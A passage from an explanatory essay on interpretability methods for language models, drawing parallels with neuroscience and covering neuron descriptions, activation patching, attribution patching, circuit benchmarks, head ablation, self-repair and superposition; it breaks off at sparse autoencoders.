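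People who lose parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally, so the cell's role is unlikely to be recognising Halle Berry. Quian Quiroga's team suggested a role in long-term memory instead, but the recordings could not test this.

### Describing a neuron in a language model

To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers search a large body of text for whatever activates it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They ran a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text through the model, recorded each neuron's activation at every token, and kept the excerpts that activated it most strongly.

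Because these neurons are gated, the team collected strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. One neuron's most positive excerpts mention the East Coast and the eastern Sierra, while its most negative ones concern the Pacific Northwest, which a list of positive excerpts alone would have missed.

The next step, which many studies leave out, is to sample weaker activations. A neuron that is active on one token in a hundred is active 100 million times in ten billion tokens, and the top 20 excerpts are a tiny and unusual fraction of those. A fairer sample includes activations from each of several strength bands, along with text on which the neuron is inactive. Choi's team wrote its descriptions using only the excerpts with the strongest activations, and acknowledged that some of the behaviour it wanted to explain depended on weaker ones.

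The next step is to describe what activates the part. Transluce gave a language model 10 to 20 excerpts with the most activating tokens marked, and had it write 25 candidate descriptions. For one neuron, the excerpts included an English legal notice in capitals, a passage of Russian and a passage of Italian. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Another candidate, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

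### Scoring by simulation

The scoring method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in a version of GPT-2. They then gave a language model only the description and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

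The invented example below uses a neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The research group EleutherAI uses this case to explain scoring. The last two columns show guesses based on two descriptions of the neuron, one broad and one exact.

| Token | Real activation | Guess from "the word *stop*" | Guess from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
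| stop | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.64** | **0.99** |

With a for the real activations, s for the guesses, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

For the broad description this comes to 52/√(69.5 × 96), or 0.64.

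The two descriptions lead to the same guesses on "Don't stop now", so only the bus stop example separates their scores. A test set of strongly activating text contains few examples like the bus stop one, so it hardly penalises a description for being too broad, which is EleutherAI's main complaint about the method. Adding random text is of limited help, because most of it doesn't contain the word "stop".

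The early results were still poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored badly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the descriptions in which GPT-4 had the most confidence and tested more strictly whether each neuron was active on all the text that referred to the described concept and on no other text. Error rates were high, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that the concept affected the model's output through them.

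### Better descriptions since 2023

The Transluce team's two main changes were to train small models specifically for describing neurons and for guessing activations, and to keep the best of many candidate descriptions. This cost about five cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score.

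The model that did the guessing had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have biased the comparison towards them. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated it with an ordinary language model as the guesser. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 against 0.34, but both scores had fallen. The scores therefore depend on the guesser as well as on the descriptions. The model, the text and the guesser had all changed since 2023, so the rise from that year's average of 0.151 to 0.61 does not show that the neurons are four times better understood.

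Other work has changed what counts as a good description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five ways of scoring descriptions that take less compute than earlier methods. One scores how understandable the effects of intervening on a feature are, and it accounted for some features that existing methods had missed. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues against giving every neuron a single description, because the description becomes vague when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In November 2026, testingthewaters discussed newer results from Goodfire, whose researchers say that most neurons in the models they studied fire in only one kind of context and for one reason.

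### What a part adds to the output

We can know exactly which inputs activate a neuron and still not know what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might raise the chance that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

One way to find out is to look at the neuron's output vector. A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector of the residual stream with that token's row in a table of weights, the unembedding matrix. If u is the row for some token, the score, or logit, is r(L) · u / c, where c is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector. Because r(L) is a sum of everything the parts have written, the logit is a sum too, and the share of a neuron with activation h is

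h × (w_out · u) / c

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Attention heads and whole layers also have shares, and if c is held at its value for that run, all the shares add up to the logit.

In a toy example, the residual stream has three numbers, the text is "the keys to the cabinet", the neuron's output vector is (2, −1, 0), its activation is 1.5, and c is 5.

| Next token | Row u | w_out · u | Share of the logit |
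|---|---|---|---|
| are | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.6 |
| is | (−1, 1, 0) | −3 | −0.9 |
| cheese | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The neuron raises the logit of "are" by 0.6 and lowers that of "is" by 0.9. The logit of "are" therefore rises by 1.5 relative to that of "is", which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the neuron is gated and its activation is −1.5 instead, it lowers the logit of "are" and raises that of "is".

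Multiplying w_out by the whole unembedding matrix ranks every token in the vocabulary without running any text through the model. Neuronpedia, a public website about model features, has an automatic describer called *np_max-act-logits* that uses both the text that activates a feature most and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also interprets neurons in terms of the vocabulary. To compare two descriptions of a neuron, it has a language model judge which one better fits a passage that strongly activates the neuron. The judge is told to let a description win if any one of its themes fits and not to penalise the others. That seems reasonable for a neuron with several functions, but it also favours a description that covers many themes, some of them wrong.

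Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a neuron has through later parts of the network. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the neuron's total effect by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. This estimate includes many of the routes through later layers. They use a similar calculation to trace the activation back to the earlier tokens that caused it.

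Distant effects were large in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers, so someone who reads a short excerpt around the most active token will often miss the words that made the neuron fire. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

Arora and colleagues then had language models write separate descriptions of inputs and outputs, and compared their scores with those of a human expert's descriptions. They used eight groups of neurons that help the model being studied name the capital of the state containing Dallas. On inputs, the language models scored 0.77 and the expert 0.78, but on outputs the language models scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. This suggests that people find it harder to describe what a group of neurons does than what activates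 it, though eight groups from one well-studied task is a small sample.

### Linear probes

Probes start from a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and not from a part. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · r + b)

where r is the activity, p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural, and σ is the same squeezing function as in gated neurons. A researcher adjusts w and b on sentences with known answers and then measures the probe's accuracy on new ones.

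Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute by itself, but it may still learn the task rather than read the property from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by assigning each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the network represents that property.

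A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the first number in the residual stream is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and every later part multiplies this number by zero. The probe will be right every time, yet changing the number won't change the output. Something like this could easily happen in a transformer, because whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until something cancels it. For example, a probe at layer 20 may be reading information that layer 2 wrote and no part after layer 3 uses.

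A failed probe can also mislead. If a property depends on two numbers in an exclusive-or pattern, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a later MLP block may be able to compute the property.

### Descriptions that change with the text

The choice of text matters for all these methods, and most of all for descriptions based on top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear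 and confident description of the unit, but would have missed the patterns in the other two.

The team then showed each set of ten sentences to two annotators without telling them how it had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Part of the reason is that each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space. Neighbouring sentences in that space tend to be about similar things, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything.

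Randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as the units, with patterns in 82% of sets. This result is weaker evidence against MLP neurons, because the units in this experiment were single coordinates of the vector at the end of a layer, which the architecture gives little reason to prefer over other directions. The warning about text applies to both these coordinates and MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found stable relationships for only about 2% of the pairs of units and words they tested. In those pairs, the word became steadily more or less common along the unit's direction in all four collections.

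testingthewaters raises the same issue about Goodfire's results and would like to see descriptions tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Those are the cases where a safety researcher would most want a description to hold.

### From an active area to a mental process

Some brain imaging studies find an area active during a task and conclude that the task involves a particular mental process, because earlier studies found the same area active during that process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this argument reverse inference and described an "epidemic" of it. For example, one study of rats found that mothers had more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, when suckling their pups than when receiving cocaine, and concluded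 that suckling was more rewarding.

Activity in a brain area proves that a person is using a particular mental process only if no other process activates that area. To find out how strong the evidence is when other processes do, Poldrack tested whether activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19% of those that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of those that didn't (199 of 2,353). Activity there was therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it.

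Seeing the scan multiplies the odds that the task involves language by this ratio, called the Bayes factor. If the task was as likely as not to involve language, the odds rise from 1 to 2.3 and the probability from 50% to 69%. If the probability started at only 20%, it rises to 36%, so the task still probably doesn't involve language. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

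Smaller regions did better. Poldrack got a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The figures are rough because the database sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention" and held only part of the published research.

The same calculation applies when a neuron labeled "deception" becomes active while a model answers a question. To judge whether the model is deceiving anyone, an investigator also needs to know how often the neuron is active during honest answers. Labels derived from top examples don't include that rate, and it may be high. Choi's team found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

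## Switching parts off and swapping their activity

Recordings can show what makes a part active and what information its activity holds, but to find out whether the rest of the system depends on that part, researchers have to interfere with it and see what changes.

### Lesions and dissociations

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could repeat a short string of digits as well as most people, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events.

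When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuroscientists call the result a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the damaged area has a special role in the impaired ability, which may just be harder than the other. A weak car battery can run the radio but not start the engine, although both depend on it. Similarly, damage almost anywhere in the brain might impair memory of an hour-old conversation before it impaired the ability to repeat seven digits.

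Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the opposite case in 1969. Their patient K.F., who had damage to the left side of the cortex, could repeat only one or two digits reliably, but his long-term memory was normal.

| | Repeating digits | Forming lasting memories |
|---|---|---|
| H.M. (hippocampus and nearby tissue) | Normal | Severely impaired |
| K.F. (left cortex) | Severely impaired | Normal |

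Together the two cases form a double dissociation. If lasting memory were merely the harder ability, K.F. should have lost it too.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has a separate module for each ability. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial network he had trained to read words. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage in another place could do the reverse. The network had no separate parts for the two kinds of word, but the damaged places contributed differently to reading.

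### Silencing part of a brain for a short time

Strokes and accidents rarely damage exactly the area a researcher wants to study, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Transcranial magnetic stimulation partly avoids both problems. A coil against the scalp produces a magnetic pulse that briefly disturbs the cortex underneath, so researchers can compare the same person with and without the pulse. They can also vary its timing to find out when a task depends on that area. Vahe Amassian and colleagues reported in 1989 that people could not see letters flashed on a screen when they received a pulse over the visual cortex about a tenth of a second later. Earlier or later pulses had little effect. The method mostly reaches the brain's surface, and the disturbance can spread to connected areas.

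Optogenetic silencing is more precise. Experimenters give one type of cell a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then shine light into the brain to stop those cells from firing. The cells recover soon after the light goes off.

The effect of silencing cells can depend on how long they are silenced. In a 2011 study, Inbal Goshen and colleagues taught mice to fear a place, and weeks later silenced cells in the hippocampus. Silencing the cells only while the mice were back in that place impaired the memory. Silencing them from half an hour before the mice returned did not, apparently because other brain areas had time to take over.

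Briefly silencing a part can also make it seem more important than it is. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a learned pattern of lever presses, but rats that had permanently lost the same area could still perform it. The sudden loss of input had probably upset other areas that could produce the movements without the motor cortex. The same problem can affect experiments on artificial networks, because switching off one part can give the others an input they have never received.

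### Ablating and patching a network

An experiment on a language model starts with a behaviour, such as continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The researcher then needs an altered input that changes only the property being studied, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. "The key to the cabinet" works well because it has the same number of words in the same order. An unrelated sentence would also change the topic and the grammar, so a part could appear important only because it responds to those differences.

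The last thing to choose before intervening is a metric. A common one is the logit difference, here the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Accuracy is easier to understand, but it misses any effect too small to change the model's answer.

To ablate a part, the researcher replaces its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on the altered input. Suppose a head writes 5.0 along some direction for "keys", 4.0 for "key" and 4.4 on average over ordinary text. Replacing its output for "keys" with zero removes 5.0, most of which has nothing to do with whether the noun is singular or plural. If later parts rely on receiving about 4, they may fail for that reason alone, much as silencing the motor cortex may disrupt other brain areas. Using the average removes only 0.6, while using the value for "key" removes 1.0, the difference between plural and singular. The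 average can also give later parts a value the head never produces, such as 0 when the head writes 1 and −1 equally often.

Activation patching uses the same two inputs. The researcher runs the model on the original, or clean, prompt and saves the activity of every part. The next step is to run the model on the altered prompt while replacing one part's activity with its saved value. The recovered fraction is

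(patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

where each term is a logit difference. If the clean prompt gives 3.0, the altered prompt −1.0 and the patched run 2.0, the fraction is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so patching this one part restores three quarters of the effect. The fractions for different parts need not add up to 1, because several parts may each be able to restore the same answer. A single fraction can also be above 1 or below 0.

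Copying clean activity into the altered run tests whether a part can restore the behaviour when everything else still reflects the altered prompt. Copying altered activity into the clean run tests whether the part is needed. The two tests can give opposite results, for example when the choice of "are" depends on two heads, either because both must send a plural signal or because one is enough.

| | Restoring one head in the altered run | Disrupting one head in the clean run |
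|---|---|---|
| The model needs both heads | No effect recovered | Whole effect lost |
| Either head is enough | Whole effect recovered | No effect lost |

A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss both heads in one of these cases.

### Following a single connection

Patching an early head changes what all later parts receive from it. Path patching isolates the head's effect through a single route. To measure how much head A affects the answer through a later head B, the researcher computes what B would output if A's contribution to B's input came from the altered prompt and the rest came from the clean one. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing B's usual output with the computed one.

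Suppose completely disrupting A lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, and disrupting only the route through B lowers it to 1.4. That route can then account for 1.6 of the 2.0 that A contributes.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching in 2022 to study how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task, called indirect object identification, has become a standard test for these methods. Testing every route takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and there are also routes through MLP blocks.

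### The gradient shortcut

As Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, patching needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the patches together:

attribution = (original activation − altered activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. One backward pass gives the gradient for every part, so the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many parts the model has.

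The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose a part affects the metric only through a later neuron that computes max(0, h − 1), where h is the part's activation. If h is 0 on the altered prompt and 3 on the original, the true effect is 2. But the estimate is 0 if it uses the gradient from the altered prompt, which is 0, and 3 if it uses the gradient from the original prompt, which is 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between the two prompts. In this example the gradient is 0 for the first third of the steps and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct.

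Attention heads cause a similar problem. When a head gives 99% of its weight to one position, a small change in the scores barely affects that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would move that weight to another position. GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), calculates this gradient as if the scores were half as large. In this example, if there are only two positions, that makes the gradient about four times larger.

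*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the shortcut's error on the five parts with the largest true effects. The average error was 18% of the range of true effects for GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall. One of GPT-2's heads ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the shortcut, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold.

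Some earlier corrections looked only at how sharply the part's own activation function bends. Zhang and Wang found that this had almost no correlation with how sharply the response of the whole network bends (r = 0.04), and that correcting for it made the errors worse. Their own correction adds the term

½ δᵀHδ

to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. This accounts for the way the gradient itself changes near the starting point. The size of the new term relative to the original estimate serves as a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were that bad.

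Applying the correction in five small steps reduced GPT-2's error from 18% to 3%. For Llama on factual recall, the error only fell from 53% to 49%, so the important heads there still need exact patches. A single large step can increase the error, as it did for Pythia-410M on the name task, from 22% to 47%.

Jantsch and colleagues' method starts from the output vector for the right answer and works backwards through the model to find which direction at each earlier point would favour that answer. It doesn't need an altered prompt. When they kept only the prompt tokens that the method ranked highest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retained more of its confidence in the right answer than with any rival method, on all three datasets. Those results are for input tokens, though, and a method that ranks tokens well may not rank heads well.

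### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, scores methods for ranking a model's parts by importance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that extended the benchmark into a community-wide comparison.

For each ranking, the benchmark keeps a small percentage of the highest-ranked parts running on the original prompt and gives every other part its activity from the altered prompt. It measures the recovered fraction, then repeats this with larger percentages. The score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of recovered fraction against percentage kept. It would be about 1 if even the smallest set of parts matched the full model.

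In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested many methods of ranking a model's parts, using 12 combinations of task and model. Their own method learns the ranking through training. At each step, it picks a random number k, leaves the activity of the k highest-scoring parts mostly unchanged, replaces most of the activity of the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer.

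The table gives average scores on the benchmark's validation set for rankings of heads and MLP blocks. The CPR averages for exact patching come from the separate scores for the 12 combinations.

| How the method ranks parts | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, restoring one part at a time | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gradient at a single point | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Exact patching, disrupting one part at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
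| Gradient averaged over ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Another implementation of attribution patching did better than the single-point gradient in the table, scoring between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten combinations with results.

Exact patching, which Zhang and Wang treat as the gold standard, does surprisingly badly, especially when it restores one part at a time. A random ranking would get a CPR of about 0.25. Exact patching gives the true effect of changing one part, but if a behaviour needs several parts together, restoring any one of them may achieve nothing, and the ranking will then be close to arbitrary. Exact patching also took at least 63,000 forward runs per task, while Matryoshka Attribution took 500 training steps.

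The CPR figures exaggerate the new method's lead. A set of parts can score above 1 by leaving out parts that push towards the wrong answer, because its margin in favour of the right answer is then larger than the full model's. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the version of Matryoshka Attribution that ranks connections between parts scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. A set of parts that exceeds the full model's margin by that much poorly describes how the model normally behaves.

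CPR also gives most weight to large circuits. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced compactness, which measures how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method does only slightly better than averaging the gradient over ten steps (0.48 versus 0.47).

The benchmark has another score, CMD, which measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's at different circuit sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD scores for a gradient method called RelP on Llama 3.1. If a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, its CPR score improves but its CMD score worsens. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the goal is a small circuit or one that closely matches the model.

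### How much one to five heads can matter

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that whole abilities depend on. They studied six Llama and Qwen models, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and testing each one separately would take 1,024 evaluations. To find the heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Bair and colleagues used 100. In each evaluation they set about 20 heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems. They varied the choice at random, but balanced it so that each head was off about twice. They then fitted the equation

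accuracy in run i = baseline + sum of the effects of the heads that are off in run i

There are far more unknown effects than measurements, so many sets of effects would fit the data. The fitting method, Lasso, penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. It should find the right heads if only a few matter and their effects roughly add up.

The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B performed without the heads that had the largest estimated effects. The figures are percent correct, except for swearing, where the figure compares the number of swear words with the intact model's.

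| Ability | No heads removed | One removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 78.5 | 50.4 | 30.1 |
| Writing code | 58.4 | 57.0 | 42.4 |
| Swearing when asked for swear words | 100 | 18.2 | 14.6 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 |

Across the six models, removing five maths heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 to 61 percentage points, while the average score on four general tests fell by no more than 1.3. Replacing the heads' output with its average instead of zero made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell by 36 points instead of 41. Bair and colleagues think abilities are more localised in larger models, but the maths results don't consistently follow that pattern. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 61 points and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 23.

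These are single dissociations, so GSM8K may simply be more fragile than the general tests. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B provides some evidence for that, since it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points on average and hardly affected most of the other tests, but 6 points is far less than 41. The heads might also help with any long answer, since GSM8K requires a written solution while the general tests are multiple choice. But removing the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy by 60 points on a separate arithmetic test that is also multiple choice, which doesn't fit that explanation.

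The result is most secure for two heads, in layers 15 and 16, which account for about 35 points of the loss on GSM8K. An earlier study of arithmetic had already identified both, and they also rank highly in Matryoshka Attribution. The rest of the list is less stable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues removed every head in turn.

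The heads are also far from sufficient, as the model performed badly when the team kept them and removed most of the others. Some important heads affect several abilities. Removing a single head in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths scores by 81 points, code by 63 and the general tests by 38, often because the model repeated itself. Bair and colleagues call such heads "universal heads" and left them out of their lists, which makes the remaining heads look more specialised as a group.

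### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose two heads can each supply the signal that the subject is plural, and a later part of the model needs it from only one of them.

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 |
| Head B | 3.0 |
| Both | −1.0 |

If two heads are interchangeable, ablating one at a time would make both look useless, although the model can't do the task without at least one of them. Ablating pairs would reveal their role, but would not be enough for three interchangeable heads. A model with 1,024 heads has 178 million groups of three, which would take nearly seven months to test at a tenth of a second each.

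In real models, some heads also change what they do when another head fails. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that normally supply the name "Mary", other heads that had contributed little began to supply it.

Researchers can measure this self-repair by comparing a part's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If direct logit attribution shows that a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.5, later parts have made up for the other 1.5, or 75% of the head's contribution.

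Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that removing one attention layer from a language model could make a later one compensate, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's top-scoring answer, also lowered it less after the removal. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches units off at random, so it had not learned to compensate by training with missing parts.

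In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the work to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting. Part of it came from the final rescaling step, in which the model divides the final vector by a factor that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head can shorten the vector and so lower the factor, which makes every other contribution larger. If the factor falls from 5 to 4.5, the other contributions grow by 11%, even if no other part changes its output. In their experiments, rescaling restored up to 30% of the lost direct effect.

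Bair and colleagues' comparison of search methods gives newer, indirect evidence that heads depend on one another. In one search they tested every head once and removed the five with the largest effects. In another they removed the most important head, retested the rest, and repeated this until they had removed five. Swearing fell by 60 points with the first search and 88 with the second. Rhyming fell by 43 and 59 points, and maths by 48 and 55. If each head's effect stayed the same after others were removed, retesting would have made no difference, apart from measurement noise.

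### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Redundancy can hide a part that matters. Patching along a direction can do the opposite and make an irrelevant part look important. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how in 2023 with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, their activations are

(x, 0, x)

and the output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. The third neuron does all the work. The first one varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second affects the output but is always zero, so it forms a dormant pathway.

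Running the network on x = 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and running it on x = 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We can patch the direction that corresponds to the sum of the first two activations, rather than a whole neuron, from the second run into the first. Their sum changes from 1 to 5 while their difference stays at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The activations are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

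The patch makes the network behave exactly as if the input were 5, but it does so by using information from a neuron that the output ignores to activate one that is normally silent. Patching the first two neurons completely shows that this apparent success is misleading, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in an MLP layer substantially affected which name the model predicted, although patching the whole layer did very little. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the component of the direction that couldn't affect later parts of the model.

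Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attributed the practical examples to how his team had trained and tested its directions. Whichever side is right about the definition, patching the whole layer as well takes only one more run per prompt, and it would have given a clear warning in the GPT-2 case.

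## Neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights: which unit to use

A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. For example, one neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ablating it may change the output, but that doesn't show which of those responses mattered, or whether they share something nobody has noticed.

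From about 2023, many interpretability researchers avoided the problem by training a second model to find better units. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons, and another group split the weights of a whole language model into parts.

### Three features in two numbers

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a network has to store three features, "cat", "car" and "tree", but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others:

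cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Stored vector | Result for "cat" | Result for "car" | Result for "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
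| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present and at half strength when two are present, but it recovers none of them when all three are. Superposition therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. That is plausible for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with cats or cars.

Both stored numbers are polysemantic. One is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a tree, and the other is positive for a car and negative for a tree. With more dimensions, the features interfere much less. Two random directions in Llama-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in this example.

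*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, describes one of these networks, which had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, which is the subject of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, and rotating them by 45 degrees aligns each feature with a single axis.

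Neuroscientists have found something similar in the brain and call it mixed selectivity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular position during one kind of memory test.

Such cells can be useful because they let later cells compute more functions. If separate cells respond to A, to B, and to A and B together, a later cell can compute exclusive-or as A + B − 2 × (A and B), which it couldn't do with only the cells for A and B. In the monkeys, this mixing was weaker on trials where the animals made a mistake. Mixed responses may therefore be part of a computation, whereas superposition is a way to fit more features into the same number of neurons. A neuron's tuning curves alone don't show which of these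 explains its mixed responses.

### Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014 and that early interpretability researchers studied closely. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in this network where a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it.

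Results from language models were no better. In 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team had a person rate neurons in a one-layer transformer on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. According to Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron description project of the same year, about 1.7% of neurons in that project counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

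If superposition was the cause, the natural response was to find the overlapping directions and study those instead.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a vector x of activations into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = max(0, W_enc(x − b) + c)

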